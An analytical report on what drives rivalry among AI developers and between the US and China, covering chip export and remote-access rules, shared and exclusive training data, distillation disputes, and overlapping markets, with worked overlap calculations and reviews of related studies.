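China's commerce ministry accused the United States of stretching the idea of national security and interfering in trade between Chinese companies and those of other countries, and threatened countermeasures, according to *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) in the state-run Global Times. The foreign ministry called the US rule economic coercion and "long-arm jurisdiction", the newspaper reports in *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips*. These complaints are more about American power over third countries than about the number of chips lost.

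American lawyers have doubts about that power too. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the rule applies to foreign data-centre operators who had no part in importing the chips, and that it reverses earlier BIS advice. BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to give it authority over cloud services. The House of Representatives has passed the bill but the Senate hasn't, so it is unclear whether BIS has the authority for everything in the rule.

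Chipmakers object mainly to the cost and to the risk of permanently losing the Chinese market. Nvidia has warned its customers that the Remote Access Security Act could expose cloud companies and their clients to legal action. In May 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the earlier controls a failure, arguing that they had spurred Chinese companies to develop their own chips. Nvidia is not neutral, because it wants to keep selling to China, but its argument can be checked against what Chinese companies have done.

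### Scarcity or control?

The conflict over chips could be about getting enough of them or about who controls them. These explanations lead to different predictions, and the two governments' choices fit the second better.

Neither the American nor the Chinese government seems mainly to want more chips for its own country's developers. The United States has restricted China's access to chipmaking equipment since 2022 and to memory since 2024. This keeps China dependent on foreign chips, although Chinese buyers would compete less with American developers for those chips if China could make its own. The United States is willing to sell H200s to China, but Hindustan Times reports that China's government has in effect blocked them to push companies towards Chinese alternatives.

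Chinese companies behave differently from their government. According to ChinaTalk, ByteDance and Alibaba applied for 1.12 million H200 chips for their own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, and BIS returned the applications without a decision. The firms seem to be responding to a shortage of chips, while the states want leverage. The same chips create different kinds of conflict between companies and between governments, which a researcher who pooled the two would miss.

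Governments take some account of scarcity, as the January 2026 condition about American orders shows, but that condition applies to sales the United States has already decided to allow.

### Does mutual dependence restrain them?

Some evidence suggests that each side's leverage over the other has slowed escalation. A trade truce agreed in Busan had kept relations fairly stable since October 2025. When President Trump was asked in November 2026 why the Commerce Department hadn't acted earlier against Megaspeed, he suggested that the department's head may have wanted to avoid a "blow up" with China, according to Global News' *Trump administration moves to block Chinese remote access to U.S. AI tech*. This is weak evidence, since it is one remark about another official's motives.

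Whatever restraint existed didn't last. The new rule came out on the day Trump left for Asia to meet Xi Jinping. According to Miller, their summit in Shenzhen ended without an extension of the truce, which expires in January 2027. Days before the rule came out, Huang had resigned over a relationship with a woman whom US authorities suspect of working for Chinese intelligence. He has since returned. Rush Doshi, a former White House adviser on China, said the controversy drove the rule. If so, the United States cut China's access that week because of politics in Washington, and the amount of computing power the two countries shared had little to do with it.

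A government also loses some of its leverage when it uses it. Huawei had about a fifth of the Chinese market for AI processors in 2025, roughly double its share two years earlier. The bank UBS expects Chinese chipmakers to supply nearly 90% of the country's AI processors in 2028, up from 40% in 2025. Hindustan Times' *China’s AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips* reports that DeepSeek has been training its next flagship model on Huawei's chips.

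China will still be slow to replace Nvidia. Only a fifth of the advanced memory that the Chinese company CXMT makes is usable, and Huawei's planned chips are slower than Nvidia's best. If Chinese suppliers do catch up, the United States will lose its leverage over China's supply of computing power.

### Open models after each restriction

Restrictions may also push developers towards AI they can run without anyone's permission. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* tests this with open models, which anyone can download, modify and run on their own hardware.

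The researchers looked at activity on GitHub, a website where programmers share code, in the weeks around four American policy events: the CHIPS Act of August 2022, which subsidised American chip factories, and the export controls of October 2022, October 2023 and December 2024. They counted how often users copied ("forked") a project to work on it themselves, and compared each week with the week before the event.

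Weekly copies of large language model projects rose by 0.143 per project in activity linked to China and by 0.012 in activity linked to the United States. This is about one extra copy of each project every seven weeks for China and one every 83 weeks for the United States. The difference of 0.131 grew largest around the events that directly limited access to advanced chips. After October 2022, Chinese researchers also shifted towards methods that need less computing power.

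The weakest part of the study is how it tells the two countries apart. It had no record of where users were, so it assigned project copies made in the hours up to and including 17 to China and later ones to the United States. GitHub's records use universal time, and 17:00 universal time is the middle of the night in Beijing but around lunchtime in New York. If the study used those times unconverted, it would count a programmer who copied a project during office hours in Berlin, or before lunch in New York, as Chinese. Part of the increase attributed to China may therefore come from Europe and the American East Coast.

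The study also covers only four events, the last in December 2024, so it provides no evidence about the H200 sales or the rental rule. Interest in language models was growing fast throughout, and Chinese policy had promoted open-source software since before the controls. Most importantly for rivalry, copying code isn't a hostile act. The study is reasonable evidence that developers look for substitutes when a government restricts their hardware, as Huang argued, but it doesn't measure whether they or their governments became more hostile.

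### Calculating the overlap

The overlap score from the first section can summarise how similar two actors' sources of computing power are. In Richardson and colleagues' data, American and Chinese operators have equal shares of investment in Namibia, so its mix is (0.5, 0.5). A country with American operators but no Chinese ones has the mix (1, 0), ignoring operators from elsewhere. The top of the fraction is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5, and the bottom is √0.5 × 1 = 0.71, so the score is 0.71.

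Two countries that both rely entirely on American operators would score 1. Both are exposed to the same foreign government, but this gives neither any leverage over the other, so their high score would be a poor reason to expect rivalry between them.

For the United States and China, the more useful categories are American-designed and Chinese-designed chips. Assume that American developers use only American designs, which gives (1, 0). Rented and smuggled chips make up about 45% of China's computing power, and if all the rest were Chinese-designed, its mix would be (0.45, 0.55):

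overlap = 0.45 / √(0.45² + 0.55²) = 0.45 / 0.71 = 0.63

The true score is higher, because some of the remaining 55% is American chips that Chinese companies bought legally. If the November rule ended all remote access and nothing replaced it, smuggled chips would make up 20 of the remaining 75, or about 27%, and the score would fall to 0.34.

One hostile act would thus cut the measured overlap nearly in half, so researchers need a score from before the restrictions began.

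Because the score is the same in both directions, a better measure of leverage is the share of one side's computing power that the other side's government could lawfully switch off. The United States could lawfully switch off up to a quarter of China's computing power through rented chips alone. China could switch off almost none of the United States' computing power this way, although it could slow the supply of new chips by withholding rare earths. Researchers should record the two directions separately, because the theory of leverage predicts that the dependent side will look for substitutes and that the other side will use its leverage before those substitutes arrive.

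## Common datasets and access to data

Economists call data "non-rival" because any number of developers can train on the same dataset without using it up. Two developers can both download the same encyclopaedia, but they have to compete for the same chips. If data makes developers rivals, the cause should be that some are denied access to it or that some copy it from others.

### What developers already share

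Most large language models start from the same public text. Much of it comes from Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation that has collected more than 300 billion web pages and adds 3–5 billion a month, according to *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026). Common Crawl leaves out pages that require a login, including a lot of social media.

Figures for Common Crawl's share of the training data of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, differ. *Data Authenticity, Consent, & Provenance for AI are all broken* (2024) puts it at 60%, while *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) gives over 80% for both GPT-3 and Llama, Meta's model. The gap for GPT-3 seems to come from counting either the text OpenAI collected or the text it used in training. OpenAI's paper on GPT-3 lists 499 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), of which 410 billion, or 82%, came from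 Common Crawl. But OpenAI drew on its smaller and better sources more often, so Common Crawl supplied only 60% of the text used to train GPT-3.

GPT-3 and Meta's first Llama model were both trained mostly on Common Crawl. GPT-3's training text was 60% Common Crawl, 22% other web pages, 16% books and 3% Wikipedia (the total exceeds 100% because of rounding). According to Meta's 2023 paper, Llama's was 82% Common Crawl, 4.5% books and 4.5% Wikipedia, with code, scientific papers and a question-and-answer site together making up the other 9%.

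overlap = (0.60 × 0.82 + 0.16 × 0.045 + 0.03 × 0.045) / (0.660 × 0.824) = 0.501 / 0.544 = 0.92

The score would be 0.99 with the amounts of text that OpenAI collected. If most pairs of developers score this high, shared text can't explain why only a few of them are rivals. Qian's point that American and Chinese laboratories train largely on the same internet fits this, because hostile and friendly pairs of laboratories both do this.

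Image generators share data too. According to *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025), developers trained Stable Diffusion, Midjourney and Google's Imagen on LAION-5B, a large set of captioned image links.

The best-known disputes over such data are between developers and the owners of the works. Getty Images, a photo agency, sued the company behind Stable Diffusion in England. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recounts that the court held the model's weights are not "infringing copies" of the pictures. In a case against Anthropic in June 2025, an American judge held that training on lawfully acquired books was fair use. Rulings like these leave published works open to every developer that can obtain a legal copy. If courts required permission, rich developers could buy data that others couldn't afford.

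Some text will stay available to everyone whatever the courts decide. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) describes 8 terabytes of public domain and openly licensed text.

### How data becomes exclusive

Reddit, a discussion site, licensed its posts to Google in early 2024, for about $60 million a year according to Reuters, and to OpenAI that May. Because it sold to both competitors, the deals gave neither a reason to resent the other. In June 2025 Reddit sued Anthropic, which had no licence, accusing it of taking posts without permission.

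Exclusive access to data may also be brief. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* reports that leading laboratories pay a premium for the newest specialised datasets and practice environments, and that sellers often offer the same material to more buyers at a much lower price some months later. These later sales help followers catch up, but they give the leader little reason to single out any one of them.

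**Blocked crawlers.** Many websites now restrict AI companies' crawlers, the programs that collect web pages. *Consent in Crisis* (2024), a study by the Data Provenance Initiative, a group of AI and legal experts, examined websites' terms of service and their instructions to crawlers. In the year to 2024, new restrictions closed about 5% of the text in C4, a cleaned version of Common Crawl, and over 28% of the text from its most important and actively maintained sites. Sites restricted OpenAI's crawlers much more than other developers' crawlers.

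A crawler can ignore these instructions, but they probably hurt newcomers most, because a developer that collected the pages earlier still has its copy. Newcomers therefore have a complaint against the websites, though not against a particular competitor.

The United States and China both limit the transfer of data abroad. A US Justice Department rule that took effect in April 2025 bars or restricts bulk transfers of sensitive personal data to China and five other countries. The threshold is 100 people for genomes and 10,000 for health records. China has required operators of critical infrastructure to store personal and "important" data in the country since 2017. Under its 2024 rules, companies generally need a government security review before sending more than a million people's personal data abroad.

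The American rule is better evidence of hostility than the Chinese rules because it applies to named countries, while the Chinese rules apply to all destinations. Like the chip controls, the American rule may be a result of the rivalry rather than a cause. Neither country's rules have much effect on the public web pages that make up most of a language model's training text.

**Government data.** *Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman, 2023) compares how much software Chinese facial-recognition companies produced before and after winning police contracts. Some contracts gave companies access to much more data because some police agencies could collect far more surveillance video than others. Companies with data-rich contracts went on to develop substantially more commercial software than those with data-scarce ones. Since all of them had won police business, the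 prestige of a state contract can't by itself explain the difference.

According to the researchers' summary on VoxChina, a company can train software for both police and shops on the same video. The state could let every company use the video without losing anything, so excluding some companies is a choice.

Foreign developers have good reason to resent that choice, but Beraja and colleagues measured software and did not test whether those developers are hostile. Face data is also a special case, because police forces hold far more footage than any company. Governments have no comparable advantage in ordinary text.

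### Distillation

Distillation means training one model on another's outputs, so a developer's product can become a source of training data for its rivals. Developers routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, which carries a Reuters investigation, notes that distillation is not illegal and is common outside China too. The dispute is about distilling another developer's model without permission and on a large scale.

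In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of using many fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models (Fudan University, 2026). In September, it reported that five Chinese firms had collected more than 180 million messages in five months (Hindustan Times, *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*). ChinaTalk puts Alibaba's share at 151 million exchanges, aimed mainly at software engineering and long tasks.

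The US government took up the complaint. In April Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, promised in a memo to share information with American companies and help them coordinate their defences, as Security Management reports. Toner (2026), a former member of OpenAI's board, testified that month at a Senate hearing titled "Stealth Stealing: China's Ongoing Theft of U.S. Innovation". In July Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions. In September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA accused six Chinese firms in a joint advisory.

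China's foreign ministry rejected the US advisory on distillation as unfounded accusations and smears (Stan, 2026). Chen and Li (2026) report in the state-run Global Times that the commerce ministry called distillation a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones, and threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies. In July, Beijing had already accused American firms of training models on Chinese examples (Deccan Chronicle, 2026).

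Chinese officials were less categorical in private. At meetings in Chengdu in July, they told American officials that they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no firm commitments, according to the Reuters investigation.

#### Why the evidence is hard to judge

Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents. The documents describe researchers and companies using American models, including OpenAI's, to build training data for Chinese models such as Alibaba's Qwen. This is good evidence that distillation is common in China, but it doesn't show whether the accused companies used fraudulent accounts or how much of their progress came from distillation.

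Only the American companies have the records behind the largest numbers, and they have a stake in the result. Anthropic argues that ending distillation and evasion of the chip controls could secure a lead of 12–24 months.

The number of messages also doesn't show what they were used for. If Alibaba's 151 million exchanges were spread over five months, that is about a million a day, which 10,000 programmers could produce by sending 100 requests each. Such use would still break Anthropic's rules, because it doesn't sell Claude in China, but it wouldn't be distillation. However, Anthropic can see the content of the messages and outsiders can't, so it is better placed to judge.

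America First Policy Institute's *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* argues that DeepSeek trained on so much OpenAI output that its model often called itself ChatGPT. The model's use of that name is weaker evidence than it seems, because people have posted huge numbers of ChatGPT's answers online, and a model trained only on web pages could make the same mistake.

The two governments would also have to agree on which kinds of distillation are improper and how to gather evidence, as The Straits Times points out, but they have not agreed on either.

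#### How much of the American lead it recovers

A 2026 report on automated AI research from the Institute for Progress (IFP) says that the United States has about ten times China's computing power and a lead of about eight months, and that countering distillation could add about seven more. IFP attributes the seven months to "a US industry estimate" without giving a calculation, and that industry wants the government's help against distillation.

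IFP's later estimate, which ChinaTalk describes, does include a calculation. Leading American laboratories have about 16 times the computing power of Chinese ones, even counting what Chinese laboratories rent abroad. Based on how capabilities have grown with computing power in the past, that should give the Americans a lead of about 13 months. IFP estimates that distillation closes about 6.5 months of that lead. The remaining 6.5 months fit the measured gap, which Epoch AI puts at seven months on average, with a range of four to 14.

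The result depends heavily on the assumptions:

- **The compute advantage.** If each doubling of computing power is worth the same number of months, a 16-fold advantage (four doublings) is worth 3.25 months per doubling, and a tenfold advantage gives about 10.8 months instead of 13. Yet the earlier report's figures imply a lead of 15 months without distillation, from a tenfold advantage.
- **The distillation experiments.** IFP calibrated its estimate on DeepSeek's experiments with its R1 model. In one of them, a small model trained on 800,000 of the large model's examples went from 14.6% to 45.8% on a mathematics test, Hindustan Times reports. There, DeepSeek was teaching a small model from its own larger one. A company training a near-frontier model on a competitor's restricted one may gain less.
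- **The size of the real gap.** ChinaTalk's author thinks that the measured gap is about two months too small, because American companies hold back their best models for longer. If the gap is nine months and computing power alone would give 13, only about four are left for distillation and everything else that helps China catch up.

People who work on AI disagree about what distilled data can do. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), by a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, says that it mostly serves as a starting point and that the big gains come later, when a model practises on problems with checkable answers. By contrast, Hindustan Times reports that distillation lets Chinese developers pick up skills that American models acquired through that expensive practice. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* says that distillation can improve a model only to a limited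 extent and that Chinese laboratories have made genuine innovations.

Distillation probably closes a few months of the American lead over Chinese models, and the evidence doesn't support a more precise figure. Anthropic says its new defences have cut the data that distillers collect by 90–99%, which may allow a better test. If that reduction lasts and distillation is worth half the lead, Chinese models should fall further behind in 2027. But the United States restricted Chinese companies' access to rented chips in November 2026, which should also widen the gap, so the test won't isolate the effect of distillation.

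### Measuring common and exclusive data

#### Documented datasets

The most direct way to measure how much data two developers have in common is to compare what they say they trained on. *The Data Provenance Initiative* (2023) shows how to do this for the smaller datasets that developers use to refine a model after its first training. It traced 1,858 datasets in 44 collections to their sources, creators and licences. Tracing matters because datasets with different names can hold the same material. For example, CommonPool, a set of images and captions, overlaps substantially with LAION-5B.

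An overlap score works for developers that publish their data, but the leading companies mostly don't. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data, and California has a law on training-data documentation, though IFP calls its requirements limited. Summaries can show whether two developers used the same kinds of sources, but they are too coarse to give accurate shares for an overlap score.

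#### Similar outputs

Researchers can ask two models the same questions and count how often the answers match. Hindustan Times reports that Chinese models measurably resemble American ones.

Suppose two models each get 80% of a set of four-option questions right. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would be right on 64% of questions and would choose the same wrong answer on about 1.3%, so they would agree on about 65%. Their shared mistakes are more informative than their overall agreement. When both are wrong, they would pick the same wrong option a third of the time by chance, so a rate of 60% would suggest a common influence. But some wrong options are more tempting than others, so a better baseline is the rate for pairs of models that nobody suspects of copying.

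Even a high rate doesn't identify the influence. Two models can resemble each other because their developers used the same sources, because one copied the other, or because both trained towards the same tests. Each explanation predicts a somewhat different pattern:

| Explanation | Pattern to look for |
| --- | --- |
| Common sources | Both models also resemble older models trained on the same web pages |
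| Copying | One model moves closer to a particular competitor after that competitor's release, and picks up quirks that are rare on the web |
| The same tests | The resemblance is strong in the skills that popular tests measure and weak elsewhere |

Similar outputs can still mislead researchers. Chinese developers seem to have distilled coding ability above all, but tests also often cover coding, so a model trained towards those tests could look much like a distilled one. Models can also resemble each other because they trained on web data containing many of the same chatbot's answers. Researchers should treat similar outputs as a reason to look for documents, not as proof of copying.

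#### Licences and refusals

To measure exclusive data, a researcher could list each developer's licences with their dates and terms, then calculate the share of each developer's licensed sources that the other cannot use. The two shares can differ. For example, if A licenses ten sources and B can use eight of those and no others, B lacks 20% of A's sources while A lacks none of B's.

Most contracts are secret, so the list would depend on announcements and news reports. It should include refusals to sell access to models, which are often public.

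### Common data or exclusive data?

Exclusive data is more likely than shared data to drive rivalry. Nearly all developers use the same public web, whereas a refusal of access, like a rivalry, is between particular parties. Refusing access can also cost the refuser money, as export controls can, so refusals are better evidence of rivalry than speeches. Hindustan Times reports that Anthropic might give up about 5–7% of its revenue through its measures against distillation.

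But refusals seem to deepen rivalries more often than they start them. The United States was already restricting China's access to chips more than three years before Anthropic's accusations. Anthropic and OpenAI were already business rivals in August 2025, when Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude. Anthropic said that OpenAI had broken its terms, which forbid using the model to build competing products. OpenAI replied that testing competitors' models was standard practice.

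The reaction to distillation also depends on who does it. The Zyphra researcher writes openly that the American company prefers distilling from models to paying people for data, but the September advisory accused only Chinese firms. Part of the difference may be that Zyphra uses open models whose licences allow distillation. The rest seems to come from existing distrust of China.

Copying can still intensify a race. Roussel and colleagues' model predicts a race mainly between states that are nearly level, and distillation keeps China closer to the United States than its computing power alone would. Some followers see drawbacks in copying. Zhang Yiming, ByteDance's founder, banned the company's AI division from distilling outside models. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* gives two reported motives: he wanted to avoid angering the White House, and he believed that copying could close the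 gap but would rarely let ByteDance overtake its rivals.

None of these cases shows that access to data can start a rivalry. Evidence for this would be a case in which two developers with no earlier quarrel turned hostile after one copied the other or shut it out.

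## Overlapping markets

Developers who sell to the same customers have a reason to become rivals. Any number of developers can train on the same web pages, but a company that pays one developer to write its software has little reason to pay another for the same work. The evidence that shared markets lead to rivalry is mixed, however. Some firms that meet in many markets avoid competing with each other, and trade seems to improve or worsen relations between states depending on who sells what to whom.

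### Measuring overlap between firms

The overlap score gives both members of a pair the same number, although one firm may have much more to fear than the other. In 1996 the management scholar Ming-Jer Chen proposed a measure, market commonality, that can differ between the two sides. For each market, take the share of A's sales that A makes there and multiply it by B's share of the market. Then add up the results:

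overlap seen from A = sum of (A's sales in the market / A's total sales) × (B's sales in the market / all sales in the market)

The first part shows how much the market matters to A, and the second shows how strong B is in it.

Suppose two markets each have total sales of 100. A sells 40 in the first and 10 in the second, while B sells 30 and 60.

- A makes 80% of its sales in the first market, where B has a 30% share, and 20% in the second, where B has 60%. Seen from A, the overlap is 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.36.
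- B makes a third of its sales in the first market, where A has a 40% share, and two-thirds in the second, where A has 10%. Seen from B, the overlap is 0.33 × 0.4 + 0.67 × 0.1 = 0.20.

Firm A could reasonably regard firm B as its main rival while B worries more about another firm. Their overlap score is 0.65 in both directions, so it does not show this difference.

The gap between 0.36 and 0.20 comes entirely from the firms' sizes. Multiplying the two firms' sales in each market and dividing by the market's total gives 12 and 6, which add up to 18. Dividing 18 by A's total sales of 50 gives 0.36, and dividing it by B's 90 gives 0.20. The smaller firm therefore always has the higher score. Mint's forecasts for 2026, which put Anthropic's revenue ahead of OpenAI's, would make the overlap about 1.5 times as high for OpenAI as for Anthropic, whichever markets a researcher counts. That fits OpenAI's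 decision to cut prices at Anthropic's expense. But in 2025, when OpenAI was the larger company, the overlap would have been higher for Anthropic. The measure can't show when a large firm is focused on competing with a small challenger.

Chen paired market commonality with a second measure, resource similarity, for how alike two firms' assets are. Similar chips and data would count there.

#### Comparing product descriptions

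Firms seldom publish their sales in each market, so the economists Gerard Hoberg and Gordon Phillips compare the words that American listed companies use to describe their products in annual reports. They calculate an overlap score for each pair of companies from the distinctive words in their descriptions. If two companies each use four distinctive words and have three in common, the score is 3 / √(4 × 4) = 0.75.

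Asimakopoulos and Sarafidis (2026), in *Leverage Dynamics in Product-Market Networks*, use this measure to study how 549 American companies influence each other's borrowing. They point out that ordinary industry codes sort firms into separate groups and treat all firms in a group as equally close. Product descriptions can capture degrees of closeness, as well as cases where a firm competes with two others that don't compete with each other. Descriptions also change every year. When they held the similarities fixed over 1990–2023 instead of updating them, connected firms seemed to influence each other substantially more. An out-of-date measure of competition can therefore exaggerate such effects, and AI products change much faster than most.

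This method can understate the overlap between a large, diversified company and a smaller rival. Suppose a start-up uses four distinctive words and a conglomerate uses the same four plus twelve others about search and advertising. The score is 4 / √(4 × 16) = 0.5, although the conglomerate sells everything the start-up does. Google would look less like a competitor of Anthropic than it is. Many AI developers don't file American annual reports. A researcher could use their product pages instead, as long as he or she doesn't also use the same text to identify rivals.

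### Firms that hold back

Chen expected a firm to be less likely to attack a competitor that it meets in many markets, but more likely to retaliate if that competitor attacked first.

Suppose firm A earns most of its money in one market and firm B in another, and each has some sales in the other's main market. If A cuts prices in B's main market, it gains 3 a month. B can respond by cutting prices in A's main market, which costs A 5 a month, so A does better not to cut prices. If B sold nothing in A's main market, it could not respond this way, and A would gain from the price cut.

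Airlines are the standard test case because each route is a separate market with public records. Joel Baum and Helaine Korn studied commuter airlines in California and reported in 1996 that airlines whose routes overlapped more with those of competitors entered and left markets more often. Airlines that met the same competitors on many routes did so less often. In a 1999 study of pairs of airlines, Baum and Korn found that as contact between the two increased, the rate at which each entered the other's markets first rose and then fell. Economists who studied large American routes found higher fares where the airlines also met on many other routes, as would be expected if they were competing less aggressively.

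These results concern what firms do, so they are compatible with Kilduff and colleagues' suspicion that competitors who rarely attack each other still feel rivalry. A researcher should therefore measure attacks, such as targeted price cuts, separately from how strongly staff rate each competitor as a rival. If meeting in many markets makes AI developers hold back, the pairs that meet in the most markets should have high rivalry ratings and few attacks.

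OpenAI and Anthropic probably don't meet the conditions for restraint. OpenAI has a huge consumer business in ChatGPT, while Anthropic sells mainly to companies. OpenAI can cut prices where Anthropic earns most, but Anthropic's consumer business is too small to threaten OpenAI in return. Google sells chatbots, coding tools and cloud services, so it could respond to either of them in almost any market. If the theory holds, OpenAI and Anthropic should compete more cautiously with Google than with each other.

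### States that sell the same goods

*From Economic Competition to Military Combat* (Chatagnier and Kavaklı, 2017) found that countries that sell similar goods to the rest of the world were generally more likely to fight each other. The study used trade records from 1962 to 2000, and the result held after accounting for how much the two countries traded with each other and for their membership of global economic institutions. Chatagnier and Kavaklı argue that earlier research overlooked this tension because it mostly examined whether countries that trade with each other are less likely to fight.

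According to Bocconi University, where Kavaklı was an assistant professor, the researchers compared countries' exports across nearly 1,300 categories of goods and found that the chance of some kind of conflict rose from 10% to 25% for countries with similar exports. Form of government, balance of power, distance and level of development didn't explain the increase. The 10% starting rate is far above the yearly rate of 0.16% that Reed and Chiba found for distant states, so it probably covers a longer period or pairs already prone to conflict. The proportional increase, to 2.5 times the starting rate, is easier to apply to other pairs.

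The effect was stronger for manufactured goods than for farm products and minerals. Chatagnier and Kavaklı think lobbies are mostly responsible. An industry losing foreign customers presses its government to act against the competing country, and it gets the benefits while the harm is spread across the whole country. The American AI companies that promoted the idea of a race with China are a plausible modern case, though they mainly wanted lighter regulation and public money.

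### States that buy from each other

Trade can also make states friendlier. Kleinman, Liu and Redding (2020), in *International Friends and Enemies*, call a country an "economic friend" of another if its productivity growth raises the other's real income, and an "enemy" if that growth lowers it. In their model, governments can help another country grow at some sacrifice to themselves, for example by supporting its plans at the United Nations. They help more when their own country gains more from the other's growth.

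Kleinman and colleagues measured political closeness with votes in the UN General Assembly, formal alliances and the absence of strategic rivalry. Governments also choose to trade with their friends, so simply comparing trade with political closeness would not show which came first. The researchers therefore looked for changes in trade that politics didn't cause.

One study examined China's growth after its 1978 reforms. It used 1980 trade data to calculate how much each country would gain or lose if Chinese productivity rose and nothing else changed. Between 1980 and 2010, the countries with more to gain moved closer to China politically. The pattern was clearest in South-East Asia and in resource-rich parts of Africa and Oceania.

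The second was cheaper air travel, which most benefited pairs of countries that are close by air but far apart by sea because land lies between them. The geography of continents does not depend on whether two governments like each other. Here too, the pairs that came to gain more from each other's growth became more closely aligned.

#### Why both findings can be true

Suppose countries A and B both sell cars to C, which sells them oil. If A's factories become more productive, C gets cheaper cars and B loses customers. By Kleinman and colleagues' measure, A would become a better friend of C and perhaps an enemy of B. Chatagnier and Kavaklı would also expect much more conflict between A and B, whose exports are identical, than between A and C.

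Two countries can be both competitors and customers, and whether they are rivals depends on which relation is stronger. The United States and China have traded heavily for decades, yet they resumed their strategic rivalry in 1996 and remain rivals. One explanation is that China has moved from making clothes and toys into electronics and AI, which American companies also sell. Restrictions on both sides have ended most of the AI trade between them, but they still compete for customers in other countries. On both findings, this competition is what makes states hostile.

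Kleinman and colleagues cite a 2008 study by Philippe Martin and others, which found that globalisation made world wars less likely but wars between two countries more likely. A country with many trading partners loses less by quarrelling with any one of them than a country that depends on a single partner. Similarly, a government that can choose among American, Chinese and French AI models has less reason to side with any one supplier.

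### Whose customers do new models take?

A shared market leads to business stealing only if customers switch between sellers. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) looked for switching after major model releases. They used records of token use from Microsoft's cloud, Azure, and from OpenRouter, a service that gives programmers access to hundreds of models from different companies. For each of six successful releases in 2025, they tracked daily use of the new model and the five most popular existing models for 20 days before and after the release.

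| New model | What happened to the others on OpenRouter |
| --- | --- |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost nearly as much as the new model gained, while OpenAI's and Google's models barely changed |
| Claude 4 Sonnet (Anthropic) | Claude 3.7 Sonnet lost about as much as the new model gained, though many users stayed with it |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash (Google) | No visible losses, and total use grew |
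| Gemini 2.5 Flash (Google) | Few if any visible losses |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | Use of a DeepSeek model and Claude 3.7 Sonnet stopped growing, without a sudden drop |
| Grok Code Fast 1 (xAI) | No change in the trends of other leading models, although it won a huge share within a week |

Azure showed a similar pattern. When OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, customers quickly dropped Azure's two most popular models, but nearly all the widely used models on the platform were OpenAI's own. In these cases, a developer's new model mostly drew users from its previous one or added new use.

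That is surprisingly little business stealing for companies that treat each other as rivals, but the method could easily miss it because OpenRouter was growing so fast. JDN's *Le tsunami des IA chinoises en graphiques*, an analysis by a French business site, puts its growth at nearly 18-fold in the eleven months from September 2025, or about 30% a month. A developer with half of a market growing at that rate would fall to a 38% share in a month if its usage stayed level. It would have lost the new customers to others, but a graph of its usage would show no drop. After the release of Grok Code Fast 1, Google's and Anthropic's shares fell although use of their models didn't.

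Demirer and colleagues could not randomly choose which users got a new model, so other events in the same weeks could have affected the results. For example, xAI had made its model free on a popular coding app. OpenRouter's customers are also disproportionately start-ups, while OpenAI and Anthropic compete hardest over large companies, which often buy directly from the developers.

#### How customers choose

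Most companies on Azure rely on one model at a time. The share that used more than one in a month rose from about 25% to 50% between mid-2023 and mid-2025, but most of those companies still put over 90% of their usage on a single model. Demirer and colleagues interpret this as experimentation. A developer that loses a customer therefore usually loses nearly all of that customer's spending, which gives it more reason to watch whose models the customer is trying.

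Customers respond less to price than would be expected for an identical product, where most should move to the cheapest seller. Demirer and colleagues compared companies that host the same open model at different prices and found that a 10% lower price went with about 11% more use. OpenRouter chooses the host for some customers, so even this modest response may partly reflect automatic routing. The estimate covers only open models and short periods, but it suggests that a price cut alone wins few customers quickly.

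Different models also lead in different uses. Programming made up almost half of recent use in the 2025 data, and Anthropic's models were widely preferred for it until xAI's arrived. Google led in just over half of the categories. In most categories, two or three developers had most of the usage, while the market as a whole was less concentrated. Two large developers can therefore compete little if one serves programmers and the other translators.

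### A crowded frontier

Developers can compete over performance even when they share few customers. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) studies LM Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. The site rates models much as chess players are rated, so people prefer a model with a 100-point lead about 64% of the time. The data cover 422 models from 59 organisations between March 2024 and September 2026.

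From July 2024 to September 2026, the gap between the first-ranked model and the tenth fell by 53%, and the gap between the first and the fiftieth fell by 66%. The number of developers within 100 points of the leader rose 2.4-fold, so the gaps did not narrow only because leading companies released more models.

Developers improved most in the categories where they were furthest behind competitors. Among 12 developers with enough releases to analyze, being 10 points further behind the best competitor in a category such as coding or mathematics was associated with 4.8 points more improvement in the next release. Some catching up would happen by chance, because an unluckily low score tends to be followed by a higher one, but Raman and colleagues' checks suggest that chance doesn't explain all of the improvement.

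Developers nevertheless kept different strengths. Raman and colleagues measured these by adjusting the scores for each developer's overall strength and each category's overall difficulty. Of the 104 combinations of developer and category, 29 stayed above or stayed below expectation in every quarter. Cohere was always better than expected at creative writing. Google's and Meta's models resembled each other, with strengths in creative writing and long conversations and weaknesses in coding and mathematics. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models fell into a different group. That fits the rivalry between OpenAI and Anthropic, but they are only one pair, and a leaderboard measures what visitors to a website like rather than what businesses buy.

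Their model explains how developers can converge in some ways and still differ in others. Suppose two developers are good at different skills, and each gets four times as much from investing in its strong skill as its competitor would. Then, in one equilibrium, each invests only in its strong skill. But developers with very different methods can also end up with almost identical strengths, because the same leaderboard rewards both. Similar products are therefore poor evidence that two developers use similar methods or copy each other.

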